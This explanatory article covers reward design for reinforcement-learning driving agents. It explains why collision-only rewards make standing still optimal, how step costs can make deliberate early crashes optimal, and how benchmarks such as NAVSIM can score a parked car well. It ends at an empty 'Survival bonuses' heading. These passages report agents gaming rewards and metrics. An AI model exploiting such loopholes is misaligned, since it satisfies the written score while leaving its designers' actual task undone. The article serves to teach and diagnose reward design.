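# Collision-only rewards in reinforcement learning: why agents learn to stand still, and what dense shaping changes

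## Rewards, returns and what a collision-only signal tells an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as possible. Engineers use it to train simulated cars, mobile robots, game-playing programs and language models. The designer decides what earns reward. For a machine that moves among people and walls, an obvious choice is to subtract points whenever it hits something. If this penalty is the only part of the reward, a car that never leaves its parking space gets a perfect score. Designers often add other terms to the reward, such as for making progress along the route or keeping clear of obstacles. Whether these terms help depends on why the car stood still, which can happen for two different reasons.

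### The basic vocabulary

The agent is the learner, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent observes the current state (for a car, its own position and speed, the road ahead and the other vehicles), takes an action such as braking or steering, and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. A policy can be probabilistic, so that in a given situation the agent brakes nine times out of ten and swerves the tenth. An episode is one run from a starting position until it meets an ending condition set by the designer. In *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator, a car's episode ends when it reaches its goal, collides, rolls over or touches the edge of the road, or after 1,500 steps (50 seconds) if none of these happens.

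Training does not aim at the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards over the rest of the episode, which usually gives later rewards less weight:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. This gives the agent a mild incentive to reach rewards sooner. It also gives the agent an incentive to delay penalties, since a crash penalty of 1 counts as 0.86 if the crash is 15 steps away and less if it is later. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study from the self-driving company Waymo, discounts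 far more steeply, with γ = 0.92, so a crash 15 steps ahead carries about 0.29 of its full weight.

The return varies by chance, since an agent following the same policy may meet a pedestrian on one run and an empty street on the next. The value of a state under a given policy is the average return the agent can expect from that state onward. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. "Optimal" therefore always refers to the reward as written, even if the designer intended something else.

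### How learning algorithms use rewards

A policy-gradient method directly adjusts the policy, typically a neural network whose weights determine the probability of each action. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, calculates the return that followed each action, and changes the weights so that actions with high returns become more probable. The simplest version, REINFORCE, uses the raw return, which makes the updates very noisy. Many later versions subtract a baseline, usually a learned estimate of the state's value, so that an action becomes more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two relatives of this method, proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic, as the dominant choices in recent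 driving research. These methods learn only from differences in return. If no car in a batch crashes, a collision-only reward gives every episode a return of zero, so the batch provides no reason to prefer one action over another. For many common kinds of policy, the policy-gradient method provably converges, but to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves, although a very different one might do better.

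Q-learning takes a less direct route. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and it mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, with some random choices mixed in. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a small learning rate. Suppose all estimates start at zero, α is 0.1, and a car accelerates into a wall for a reward of −1 that ends the episode. The estimate for accelerating in that state falls from 0 to −0.1. On a step without a collision the bracket comes to zero and nothing changes. Estimates spread backwards from state to state through the maximum, and this has an odd consequence for penalties. As long as braking in front of the wall still has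 an estimate of zero, the maximum there is zero, and the crash leaves no trace on the estimates one step earlier. A dangerous spot with a working brake looks harmless from a little way off.

### Sparse and dense, positive and negative

A sparse reward is zero, or constant, on almost all steps. A dense reward varies from step to step and so gives feedback on most actions. Either kind can be positive or negative. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025), a paper on speeding up Q-learning with demonstrations, describes a sparse reward as one that becomes non-zero only "upon success or failure", and a collision penalty is an example of the failure case. Driving rewards often contain sparse terms of both signs. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a car earns 1 for coming within two metres of its target, loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road, and receives zero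 on all other steps.

A reward can also become denser without changing sign. Lu and colleagues compare a binary reward, −1 when a safety event happens and 0 otherwise, with one based on distance. The distance-based collision term is min(d − 1, 0), where d is the gap in metres to the nearest other vehicle. It is zero beyond one metre, −0.5 at half a metre and −1 at contact. Neither version is ever positive, but the second becomes negative before a crash. It still stays at zero on an empty road, so density is a matter of degree. A dense reward can also be positive. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025), which trains navigation for wheeled and legged robots, includes the term 1 − tanh(d/σ), where d is the distance to the goal and σ sets the scale. This term rises towards 1 as the robot approaches the goal.

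The reward in *SceneFactory* has ten terms, and its designers label each one by density and by sign. Six of them show most of the range:

| What the term responds to | Size | Density | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 45, once | sparse | + |
| Collision | 6, once | sparse | − |
| Movement along the lane towards the goal | 2 per metre | dense | + or − |
| Position and heading within the lane | up to 0.08 per step | dense | + |
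| Short time to collision with another vehicle | 0.10 divided by the seconds remaining, per step | dense | − |
| Speed below 1 metre per second | 0.05 per step | dense | − |

Researchers disagree about whether a fixed penalty per step, which is common, counts as a sparse or a dense reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a reward that is the same on every step as sparse. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) calls a penalty of −1 per step dense. Its reason comes from MountainCar, a test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With the penalty in place, finding the goal was no longer the bottleneck, probably because when estimates start near zero, the actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, which pushes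 it to explore. The definition above still classes a constant penalty as sparse, because the agent receives the same penalty on a given step whatever it does.

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, distinguish two kinds of sparsity. Spatial sparsity means that few actions earn high reward, and temporal sparsity means that reward comes only after a long run of actions. Either can occur without the other. A prize at the end of a maze is sparse in both respects. A collision-only reward is temporally sparse, since the penalty for a bad decision may come many steps later, but it is not spatially sparse, because the maximum reward is zero and almost any cautious action earns it. In Vastola and Rajan's mathematical model, where an agent learns to pursue a moving target, spatial rather than temporal sparsity can slow learning exponentially.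 If that result carries over to collision-only rewards, algorithms should find the maximum score fairly easily, but an agent can achieve it without going anywhere.

### The collision-only reward and why designers use it

A collision-only reward is negative when the agent collides or leaves the road, and zero otherwise. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) defines a similar reward that gives a whole drive 1 if there was no crash and 0 if there was. Subtracting 1 from every drive's total changes these values to 0 and -1 but leaves the ranking of drives the same, so this is the same signal.

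Collision-only rewards are appealing partly because a simulator can detect a crash without any theory of driving. Lu and colleagues check whether the rectangle around the car overlaps the rectangle around another object. *SceneFactory* registers a collision when the contact force reaches 25 newtons. Detection can still go wrong, although engineers can find and repair the faults. Cars in *SceneFactory* drop onto their suspension at the start of each episode, which produces large false forces, so the software ignores collisions for the first 24 steps. The underlying map data also label some parking-lot entrances as road edges, so a car whose goal lies inside the lot cannot reach it without incurring a penalty of 20.

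Good driving is much harder to express as a reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to measure all of these and combine them into one number, on behalf of passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians whose interests differ. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well such a formula serves those interests. They also asked researchers how they had designed their published driving rewards. Researchers from eight publications answered, and all had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove to their satisfaction.

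Knox and colleagues note that a reward is indifferent to any outcome it omits, and a collision-only reward omits arriving. Researchers who use such signals tend to rely on something else to teach the policy to drive. Lu and colleagues call designing a reward for good driving an open challenge, so their main reward covers only safety, while a second training objective pulls the policy towards what human drivers did in more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving. Zhang and Cho train their policy to imitate a reference driver and do not use their crash signal for training. Without the imitation, neither signal would give the policy a reason to set off.

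### Two ways to end up standing still

If a trained car does not move, the cause may be an objective failure or a learning failure, and the car's behaviour alone does not show which. In an objective failure, the unwanted behaviour is optimal under the reward as written. In a learning failure, a better policy exists under that reward, but training does not reach it.

Similar distinctions appear in the literature under other names. Murphy's overview separates misspecified rewards, which an agent may maximise without doing what the user wanted, from correct rewards that are hard to optimise because feedback is rare. Knox and colleagues separate the task specification, which includes the true reward, from the attempt to solve the task, which includes the learning algorithm, the starting policy and any extra reward that exists only to guide learning. They also describe a typical learning failure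 in which an algorithm with a heavy collision penalty may correctly learn that its current policy is too dangerous to drive with, then get stuck in "a conservative local optimum of not moving". They think a better starting policy or careful shaping can get it out.

One can often tell whether the reward or the learning is at fault without training anything. The test is to run a driver known to be competent, such as Zhang and Cho's rule-based reference controller, in the simulator and compare its average return with that of a policy that keeps the agent where it is. If the competent driver scores higher, the reward does favour driving and the learning is at fault. If it scores lower, the reward is the most likely cause, although a still better driver might reverse the result.

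Learning failures and objective failures need different remedies. Longer training and better exploration can fix a learning failure, but when the objective is at fault, they only make the agent do the wrong thing more reliably. A collision-only reward is an objective failure because a safely parked car already receives the highest possible return, zero. Extra reward terms can address either kind of failure. Potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, so it can help only with learning, while other terms change the task.

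### A ten-cell road

For example, a car is on a straight road, 10 cells from its goal. At each step it can wait, which carries no risk, or move one cell closer, with probability q of a collision. A collision gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. The car must make ten forward moves without a collision to reach the goal, and the collision-only reward gives it nothing for doing so.

The number q represents skill and is 0.02 for a skilled driver and 0.2 for a novice. The example needs both values because an agent early in training drives like the novice and learns from the novice's returns, however well it might drive later. The example does not yet set the discount factor or the time limit, since both can affect how waiting compares with driving.

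Nothing can run into a parked car on this road, so waiting is safer than it would be on a real one. In one scenario that Lu and colleagues show, a car trained by reinforcement learning alone slows down in an intersection and another vehicle hits it from behind.

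## Why standing still is optimal when only collisions are scored

Under a collision-only reward, no step earns more than zero. The return is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by a power of γ, which is never negative, so neither the return nor its average over runs can exceed zero. A policy that never collides always gets a return of exactly zero, so it is optimal. Standing still is therefore optimal if it never leads to a collision.

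The proof holds for any discount factor, episode length, road layout or level of learner skill. The reward doesn't have to be sparse either. The distance-based penalty that Lu and colleagues tested starts a metre before contact, but a car that parks more than a metre away from any obstacle still gets zero, the maximum. The proof does require that waiting carry no penalty, so a fixed penalty for every step would invalidate it.

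Roboticists knew this by 1991, when Prescott and Mayhew, in *Obstacle Avoidance through Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated three-wheeled robot to avoid obstacles in a space five metres square, using only three range-finder beams. They pointed out that if only avoiding collisions earned reward, an optimal strategy would be to remain still or keep to "a small, safe, circular orbit", so they added a second reward that depended on forward speed. They also gave the robot a positive speed in every situation at the start of training, and set its initial value estimates to the highest reward it could attain, so that it would settle less quickly for a poor solution. After 50,000 training steps, the average distance between collisions had risen from about 0.9 metres to 47.4, and the average speed had more than doubled. They report no run without the speed reward, so their case for adding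 it rests only on the argument about optimal strategies.

### The ten-cell road

On the ten-cell road, a driver who risks a crash with probability q on each move reaches the goal with probability (1 − q)¹⁰. Without discounting, the expected return from driving is

−[1 − (1 − q)¹⁰]

For the skilled driver, with q = 0.02, this is −(1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about −0.18. Waiting returns 0.

| Policy | Return, penalty of 1 | Return, penalty of 100 | Chance of arriving |
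|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skilled driver, stops after five cells | −0.096 | −9.6 | 0 |
| Skilled driver, all ten cells | −0.183 | −18.3 | 0.817 |
| Novice, all ten cells | −0.893 | −89.3 | 0.107 |
| Perfect driver (q = 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each additional cell lowers the skilled driver's return, so the driver scores higher by stopping halfway than by finishing, and highest by never starting. Heavier discounting reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. The skilled driver's return is −0.175 at γ = 0.99 and −0.131 at γ = 0.92.

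Changing the size of the collision penalty doesn't stop standing still from being optimal. A penalty of c multiplies every return by c, so the policies rank in the same order for any c above zero, and at c = 0 they all tie. If the car won't move, reducing the penalty can change which policy is best only when the reward contains another term. Scaling the penalty with the force of the impact can reorder the policies that crash, but the parked car still has the highest return.

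When only collisions are scored, no driver can do better than a parked car. Knox and colleagues suggest checking a driving reward on three imaginary trips, in which the car crashes halfway, stays parked, or reaches its destination. Most people would rank them in that order, from worst to best. A collision-only reward gives them −1, 0 and 0, so parking scores the same as arriving. Whether a perfect driver sets off then depends on things outside the reward, such as the policy it had when training began. Real drivers are not perfect, and one who crashes on one trip in a million scores lower on average than a car that stays parked.

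### When a collision-only reward does produce movement

The proof holds only if the agent can stand still and standing still is safe. If either condition fails, an agent can learn something useful from collisions alone.

The simplest way to stop an agent from parking is to take away its control over speed. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) did this with a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car in *Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Computation Graphs for Robot Navigation*. The car's neural network takes in its last four camera images and a proposed sequence of steering angles, and predicts the chance of a collision at each step. The car compares many random sequences, carries out the first action of the one with the lowest predicted risk, and then repeats the process. Kahn and colleagues note that an objective built from collision probabilities must "somehow encourage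 the robot to move", so they assume a fixed speed of 2 metres per second in simulation and 1.2 on the real car.

The real car trained for four hours in the corridors of a university building. It detected collisions and backed away by itself, and needed a person only when it flipped over, about every half hour. After training, it travelled 52.4 metres on average before a crash, compared with 3.4 for random steering and 7.2 for a form of Q-learning trained on the same data. Its best run was 197 metres, nearly two loops of the floor. In simulation, Kahn and colleagues also tried a version trained on a reward for speed. Because the speed never varied, the reward was 2 on a step without a collision and 0 on a step with one, so it depended only on collisions.

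A fixed speed does not give the car a destination, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their objective was simply to keep moving. It also allows the safe circular orbit that Prescott and Mayhew described. If there is enough open floor, driving in circles forever earns the maximum reward. In a corridor too narrow for the car to circle, it has to travel along the corridor to avoid the walls, so the corridor's shape causes some of the progress that the reward doesn't require.

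A person can also supply the motion. Tordjman--Levavasseur and Caron (2025), in *Collision avoidance from monocular vision trained with novel view synthesis*, trained a policy that corrects the joystick commands of a reckless user. The robot, an upright two-wheeled machine called Upkie, adds the policy's correction to the user's command and moves at the resulting velocity. The reward on each step is

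1 − ‖a‖₁ if there is no collision, and −100 if there is

where ‖a‖₁ is the total size of the correction. The policy therefore earns most by leaving the command alone. If full forward counts as 1, cancelling it completely leaves a reward of 0 for that step, while a turn of size 0.3 leaves 0.7. A small swerve pays better than stopping, and stopping pays far better than hitting the wall.

This reward includes a term for small corrections as well as the collision penalty, and the extra term is essential. If Tordjman--Levavasseur and Caron had kept the −100 for collisions but dropped the reward for small corrections, a policy that cancelled every command would never collide and would therefore be optimal. Motion imposed from outside prevents the agent from standing still only when the agent cannot cancel it.

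With the joystick held fully forward in simulation, the robot avoided collisions for an average of 15 seconds in episodes of up to 20 seconds, compared with 4 seconds without corrections. On a course with a wall corner and a rack, it succeeded every time in simulation but 60% of the time in reality. The researchers also drove the real robot at a sofa from five starting positions, ten times each. It avoided the sofa in 90% of trials from the first position, 60% from the second and third, 40% from the fourth and none from the fifth. In most failures, it turned until the sofa was out of the camera's view, but not far enough for its body to get past. Outdoors, it consistently stopped for walls and parked cars, where standing still was appropriate, but it kept driving towards bicycles and metal gates.

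In traffic, standing still may not be safe. Suppose that on each step, another vehicle has a 0.1% chance of hitting a car that waits on the ten-cell road, and that a car is out of danger once it reaches the goal. Without discounting, waiting becomes worse than skilled driving once the episode lasts 202 steps. But at γ = 0.99, the expected discounted penalty is at most 0.091 for waiting, however long the episode lasts, and 0.175 for driving, so the car should stay put. The collision from behind that Lu and colleagues describe shows that waiting can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that a car will learn to keep moving because of that danger.

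A rule about fault can remove even this incentive. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a study in which simulated cars learn by driving among one another, measures at-fault collisions. A car counts as at fault only if the other vehicle was in front of it and it was moving towards that vehicle, so a stationary car is never at fault. The rule makes sense for assigning blame, but using it in a collision-only reward would make parking optimal again, even in the middle of a junction.

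Finally, an episode can begin with the car already at speed. In *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built from recorded traffic, a driving program plans the next four seconds, and the plan is simulated with the other road users moving as they did in the recording. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs three seconds and 22.5 metres to stop. If only collisions counted, the program would still have to steer safely through that distance. A collision-only reward can therefore teach emergency manoeuvres, but it gives the program no incentive to move again once the car has stopped safely.

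### Collision counts as a measure of driving

The same problem arises when researchers evaluate a finished policy. A benchmark that counts only collisions gives a parked car a perfect score if nothing runs into it. Zhang and Cho's crash signal has this flaw, but they avoided the problem in their tests by reporting laps completed alongside damage per lap.

One remedy is to divide the number of collisions by the distance travelled. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026), which tests groups of vehicles, reports collisions per 100 metres of total travel. A lone parked car then has no defined score, because it has zero collisions over zero metres. But a car that moves one metre and stops has a perfect score, and one parked car in a group is hard to notice because the others supply the distance. Knox and colleagues discuss miles per disengagement, a similar measure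 that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. This measure covers both progress and failure, but it doesn't account for how difficult the roads were. It also depends on the safety drivers, because taking over early can lower the miles per disengagement while raising the miles per collision.

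Other benchmarks score arrival or progress, so a car gains nothing by standing still. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a car scores 1 if it reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. *DrivingBench* (2026) tests whether AI models that process images and text can drive a real Toyota Corolla around a course. Its main measure is the furthest point the car reaches along a 127-metre centre line while staying within 4 metres of it. A run's score can depend heavily on that limit. One attempt by the model Astra scored 49% but would have scored 17% with a 3-metre limit, because the car swung wide before recovering.

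*NAVSIM* combines safety and progress in a single formula:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC (no collisions) and DAC (staying on the drivable area) multiply everything else, so a serious failure on either brings the score to zero. EP is progress along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC (time to collision) measures whether the agent keeps a safe margin to other vehicles, and C is comfort. All five terms lie between 0 and 1.

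A car that never moves scores surprisingly well under this formula. *NAVSIM* does not count collisions against a stationary car, and *FlowR2A* (2026) notes that the time-to-collision check also skips a stopped car. A car that starts at rest on the road and stays there therefore gets 1 for everything except progress. Its score is 7/12, or about 0.58, wherever the rule-based planner could have gone at least 5 metres. The second version of the benchmark adds lane keeping and another comfort term, each with a weight of 2, so the same car could score up to 11/16, or about 0.69, if it also satisfies the new rules on traffic lights and driving direction. On the first version's main set of scenes, human drivers average 0.95, well above the parked car, but a program that holds its speed and direction averages 0.22. This comparison slightly favours the parked car, because the benchmark filters out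 many scenes in which the car is at rest, and a moving car that braked hard enough to fail the comfort test would lose another 2/12.

*NAVSIM* modelled its formula on the closed-loop score of nuPlan, an earlier benchmark, but left out the part that penalizes parked cars. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) explains that nuPlan counts progress twice, once in the weighted average and once as a yes-or-no multiplier on the whole score. According to *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), the multiplier in a score of this design is zero if the car covers less than 20% of the distance an expert driver covered on the route, so a parked car scores zero overall even if it does well on safety and comfort.

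Multiplying by movement also works as a training signal. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, bred neural networks to control a small wheeled robot, keeping and recombining those with the highest value of

V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the wheels, Δv is the difference between the two wheels' speeds, and i is the reading of the proximity sensor closest to an obstacle. All three range from 0 to 1. Standing still makes the first factor zero, and spinning on the spot at full speed makes the second zero, so neither can earn anything from staying clear of the walls.

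Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA, also scores each route by multiplying the percentage completed by a factor for each infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light (*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, 2026). A parked car gets zero, but a car that finishes the route after hitting one vehicle gets 60, more than the 50 for a car that drives halfway without an infraction and then stops.

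CARLA's own protocol treats slow driving as another infraction, with a factor of 0.70. Bench2Drive's protocol leaves it out of the driving score and allows more time for the route. Together, these changes raise the score of one system, Hydra-NeXt, from 65.89 to 73.86. Bench2Drive instead measures slow driving with a separate efficiency figure, which compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 points along the route, as *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes.

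Partial credit for progress can also give equal scores to services that passengers would experience differently. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always stops halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, and they would prefer the second. If neither commits an infraction, both average 50 on Bench2Drive's driving score.

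## How arrival rewards, step costs and episode endings decide between driving, waiting and crashing

A collision-only reward gives a parked car the same return as a car that arrives. Designers usually break this tie by rewarding arrival or progress, or by penalizing time. These additions also change how parking compares with crashing. The table shows the undiscounted returns of three trips on the ten-cell road, with a limit of 100 steps. Every row includes the collision penalty of 1. The car that crashes covers four cells and crashes on its fifth move.

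| Added to the collision penalty | Arrive | Stay parked | Crash | Success rate at which driving beats parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −1 | none (a perfect driver ties) |
| 1 for arriving | 1 | 0 | −1 | above 0.5 |
| 1 for each cell covered | 10 | 0 | 3 | any |
| A cost of 0.05 per step | −0.5 | −5 | −1.25 | any |
| A bonus of 0.05 per step | 0.5 | 5 | −0.75 | none |

### Break-even risk

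The last column uses a calculation that Knox and colleagues took from utility theory. Suppose a car that sets off arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes. Setting off and staying parked have the same expected return when

G(parked) = p G(arrive) + (1 − p) G(crash)

where G is the return of each trip. Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(crash)]

Driving and parking are equally good when the car's chance of success is p, which makes the break-even crash risk 1 − p. A car that succeeds more often than p does better by driving. If p is below 0, driving is better even when a crash is certain, and if p is above 1, parking is better even for a car that always succeeds.

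With an arrival reward R, a collision penalty of 1 and no other terms, the break-even crash risk is R/(R + 1). The skilled driver arrives on 81.7% of trips and crashes on the rest, so driving beats waiting if 0.817R is more than 0.183, or R is above about 0.22. The novice arrives on only 10.7% of trips and needs an R above about 8.3. Discounting raises the threshold because arrival comes later than most crashes. For the skilled driver, it rises to 0.23 at γ = 0.99 and 0.34 at γ = 0.92. Starting closer to the goal lowers the threshold, and a novice one cell away needs only 0.25.

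The calculation assumes that a crash ends the trip, but some simulators let the car continue. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, arriving earns 1, a collision subtracts 0.75, and cars keep driving after a collision. A car that collides once and then arrives gets 0.25, which is more than the 0 it would get for waiting, so even a certain collision is worth accepting if it is the only one. If a collision ended the trip, driving would be better than waiting only when the risk of collision was below 57%.

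### An audit of published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues compared the returns for crashing halfway, staying parked and arriving, using rewards from published research on self-driving. They studied ten papers in detail and could estimate the returns for nine; in the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible. Seven of the nine rewards gave crashing halfway a higher return than staying parked.

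The usual reason is that the car collects so much reward for speed or distance before the crash that the penalty hardly matters. In a roundabout task by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, driving at 5 metres per second earns 5 every tenth of a second, and a collision subtracts 10, which the car earns back in a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of 1,225 for arriving, 601.5 for crashing halfway and −50 for staying parked. The agent still has good reason to avoid a crash if it can, because it would lose the reward for the second half of the trip. But since crashing halfway returns far more than staying parked, this reward favours setting out however dangerous the trip is.

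Rewards can still favour crashing over parking. *SceneFactory* gives a reward of 2 per metre of progress and a penalty of 6 for a collision. With these two terms alone, a car that crashes halfway along any route longer than six metres scores higher than one that stays parked. The other reward terms, some of which also apply to a parked car, would change that six-metre threshold.

Two of the nine rewards ranked the crash below parking. One, from a study of intersections by Isele and colleagues, gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of 0.8 for a four-second crossing, −10.1 for a crash halfway and −1 for waiting out the 20-second limit, so driving has a higher expected return than waiting if the car gets across more than 83% of the time. Without the step cost, the threshold would be 91%. With the 60-second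 limit that Isele and colleagues use where the car's view is blocked, and nothing else changed, it would be 65%. The time limit, which looks like a technical setting, therefore affects how high the risk of a crash can be before waiting is the better choice.

The other, from a system called LeTS-Drive, requires a success rate of 96%. It charges 0.1 per step, 0.1 for each change of speed, and at least 500 for a collision, with more at higher speeds. (Knox and colleagues' appendix prints the return for the crash as −515.71, but the formula they give for the reward comes to about −2,342, and only that value leads to 96%.)

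A break-even success rate of 96% is lenient when converted into distance. At a success rate of p, a car makes p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, plus half a trip that ends in the crash. LeTS-Drive's trips are about 40 metres long, so its reward favours driving when the car covers more than 1.02 kilometres per collision. For the intersection study, the distance is 0.11 kilometres.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often per kilometre, multiplied by 37 to approximate the effect of drink. None of the nine rewards required a lower crash rate than this estimate for drunk teenagers, and the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, allowed one 2,000 times as high. One of the nine was for a racing game, to which real-world standards don't apply. The estimates also rest on rough assumptions about route lengths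 and speeds, but a 2,000-fold gap would remain large even if those assumptions were well off.

A larger collision penalty is the obvious remedy, but Knox and colleagues consider the objection that it could leave the agent stuck in a policy of not moving. They reply that the largest penalty at which driving still beats standing still depends on how well the agent currently drives. On the ten-cell road with an arrival reward of 1, that limit is 0.12 for the novice and about 4.5 for the skilled driver. A penalty below the novice's limit is far too small for a car that will carry people. Knox and colleagues would therefore set the true reward by the level of risk that people accept, start training with a small collision penalty, and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The small initial penalty then helps the agent learn without changing the task. They suggest this schedule but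 do not test it.

### Raising the penalty from 50 to 1,000

Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, did try a much larger penalty. They trained simulated cars to turn left across oncoming traffic and to merge onto a highway. Software steered and the agent controlled only the acceleration. A crash cost 50, and failing to complete the manoeuvre earned 0. A successful left turn earned

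50 e^(−n/50) + 10

where n is the number of steps it took, each a tenth of a second.

A turn that takes 50 steps earns 28.4 and a crash loses 50, so attempting the turn has a positive expected return if the car succeeds with probability above 50/78.4, or about 0.64. When Tang and colleagues increased the crash penalty to 1,000 to make the cars safer, the required probability rose to 1,000/1,028.4, or about 0.97. Slower turns earn less and so require an even higher probability. With the larger penalty, a turn that takes the full 300 steps earns only 10.1 and requires a success probability of 0.99. The policies trained with this penalty were "overly conservative and often did not even attempt the maneuvers".

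For the left turn, this was probably a learning failure. One policy that Tang and colleagues later trained with the penalty of 50 completed all 700 of its test turns without a collision, 100 in each of seven traffic settings. A policy that crashed on 0.5% of turns would have only a 3% chance of doing that. Under the penalty of 1,000, even the slowest turn earns more than waiting if the crash risk is below 1%, so a policy better than waiting almost certainly existed, but training did not find it.

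Tang and colleagues kept the penalty at 50 and changed what training maximises. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average return, so many good outcomes can outweigh a rare disaster. Their method maximises conditional value-at-risk, the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, such as the worst tenth when α = 0.1. One neural network estimates the mean and variance of the return that follows each action, and the method penalises actions with high variance, more heavily when α is small. The policy takes α as an input, so an operator can make the same trained car more or less cautious.

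On left turns in the traffic it had trained in, the car crashed 15% of the time at α = 1 and never at α = 0.02, the most cautious setting. At α = 0.02 it also completed every merge in familiar traffic, but only 1% to 7% when the other cars were faster or more numerous, with collisions in at most 1%. At α = 0.6, it completed 70% to 94% of those harder merges and collided in at most 2%. An agent can thus become too cautious to act even if the penalty does not increase.

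### Step costs and deliberate crashes

Tang and colleagues did not penalize their cars for waiting. Many designers instead give a small penalty at every step, which gives the agent a reason to hurry, but also a reason to end the episode by any available means.

Suppose the car on the ten-cell road loses 0.05 per step, gets nothing for arriving, and can crash on purpose by driving off the road. It loses 5 if it waits for all 100 steps, and 1.05 if it crashes immediately (the collision penalty of 1 plus one step). The skilled driver makes 9.1 moves on average before arriving or crashing, so it loses an average of 0.46 for time and 0.18 for collisions, or 0.64 in total. The novice makes only 4.5 moves on average, because most trips end early. By driving, it loses an average of 0.22 for time and 0.89 for collisions, or about 1.12 in total, so it does best by crashing at once.

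The size of the step cost decides which behaviour is best:

| Cost per step | Best for the skilled driver | Best for the novice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.002 | Wait | Wait |
| 0.002 to 0.009 | Drive | Wait |
| 0.009 to 0.031 | Drive | Drive |
| 0.031 to 0.100 | Drive | Crash at once |
| Above 0.100 | Crash at once | Crash at once |

Driving is the novice's best option only within a narrow range, which an arrival reward widens. At a step cost of 0.05, an arrival reward of about 0.61 is enough to make driving better than crashing for the novice. When waiting carries no penalty, driving needs a much larger arrival reward, 8.3, to be better than waiting.

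*Reward Redesign*, the documentation of a traffic-simulation project, describes a more extreme case. The reward penalised errors in speed and spacing, so it was never positive and averaged about −0.5 per step. A full episode of 5,000 steps therefore totalled about −2,500, while a collision subtracted only 1 and ended the episode. A car that crashed at step 100 finished with about −51, and the agent learned to collide early. The documentation notes that no fixed collision penalty reliably prevents this, because the size needed depends on the episode length and the scale of the other reward terms.

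It proposes rescaling the reward so that every step earns between 0 and 1 and a collision earns 0. This mostly adds a constant to the reward at each step. When a crash can cut an episode short, the constant rewards the agent for lasting longer. If all episodes had the same length, it would make no difference, since every return would rise by the same amount.

Rules that stop unproductive episodes can also change which behaviour is best. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists some less common rules that end an episode when the car is stuck or has accumulated a large negative reward. Such rules save computing time, but with a step cost they also reduce the total penalty for failing. If the ten-cell road's episodes ended after 20 steps without movement, the penalty for waiting would be 1 instead of 5,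 and the novice would do better to park than to crash. If they ended after 10 steps, the penalty would be 0.5, less than the skilled driver's 0.64, and both drivers should park. To discourage standing still, the designer would have to penalise the stuck ending or combine it with a positive reward for driving, so that the car loses future reward when the episode stops.

### Survival bonuses

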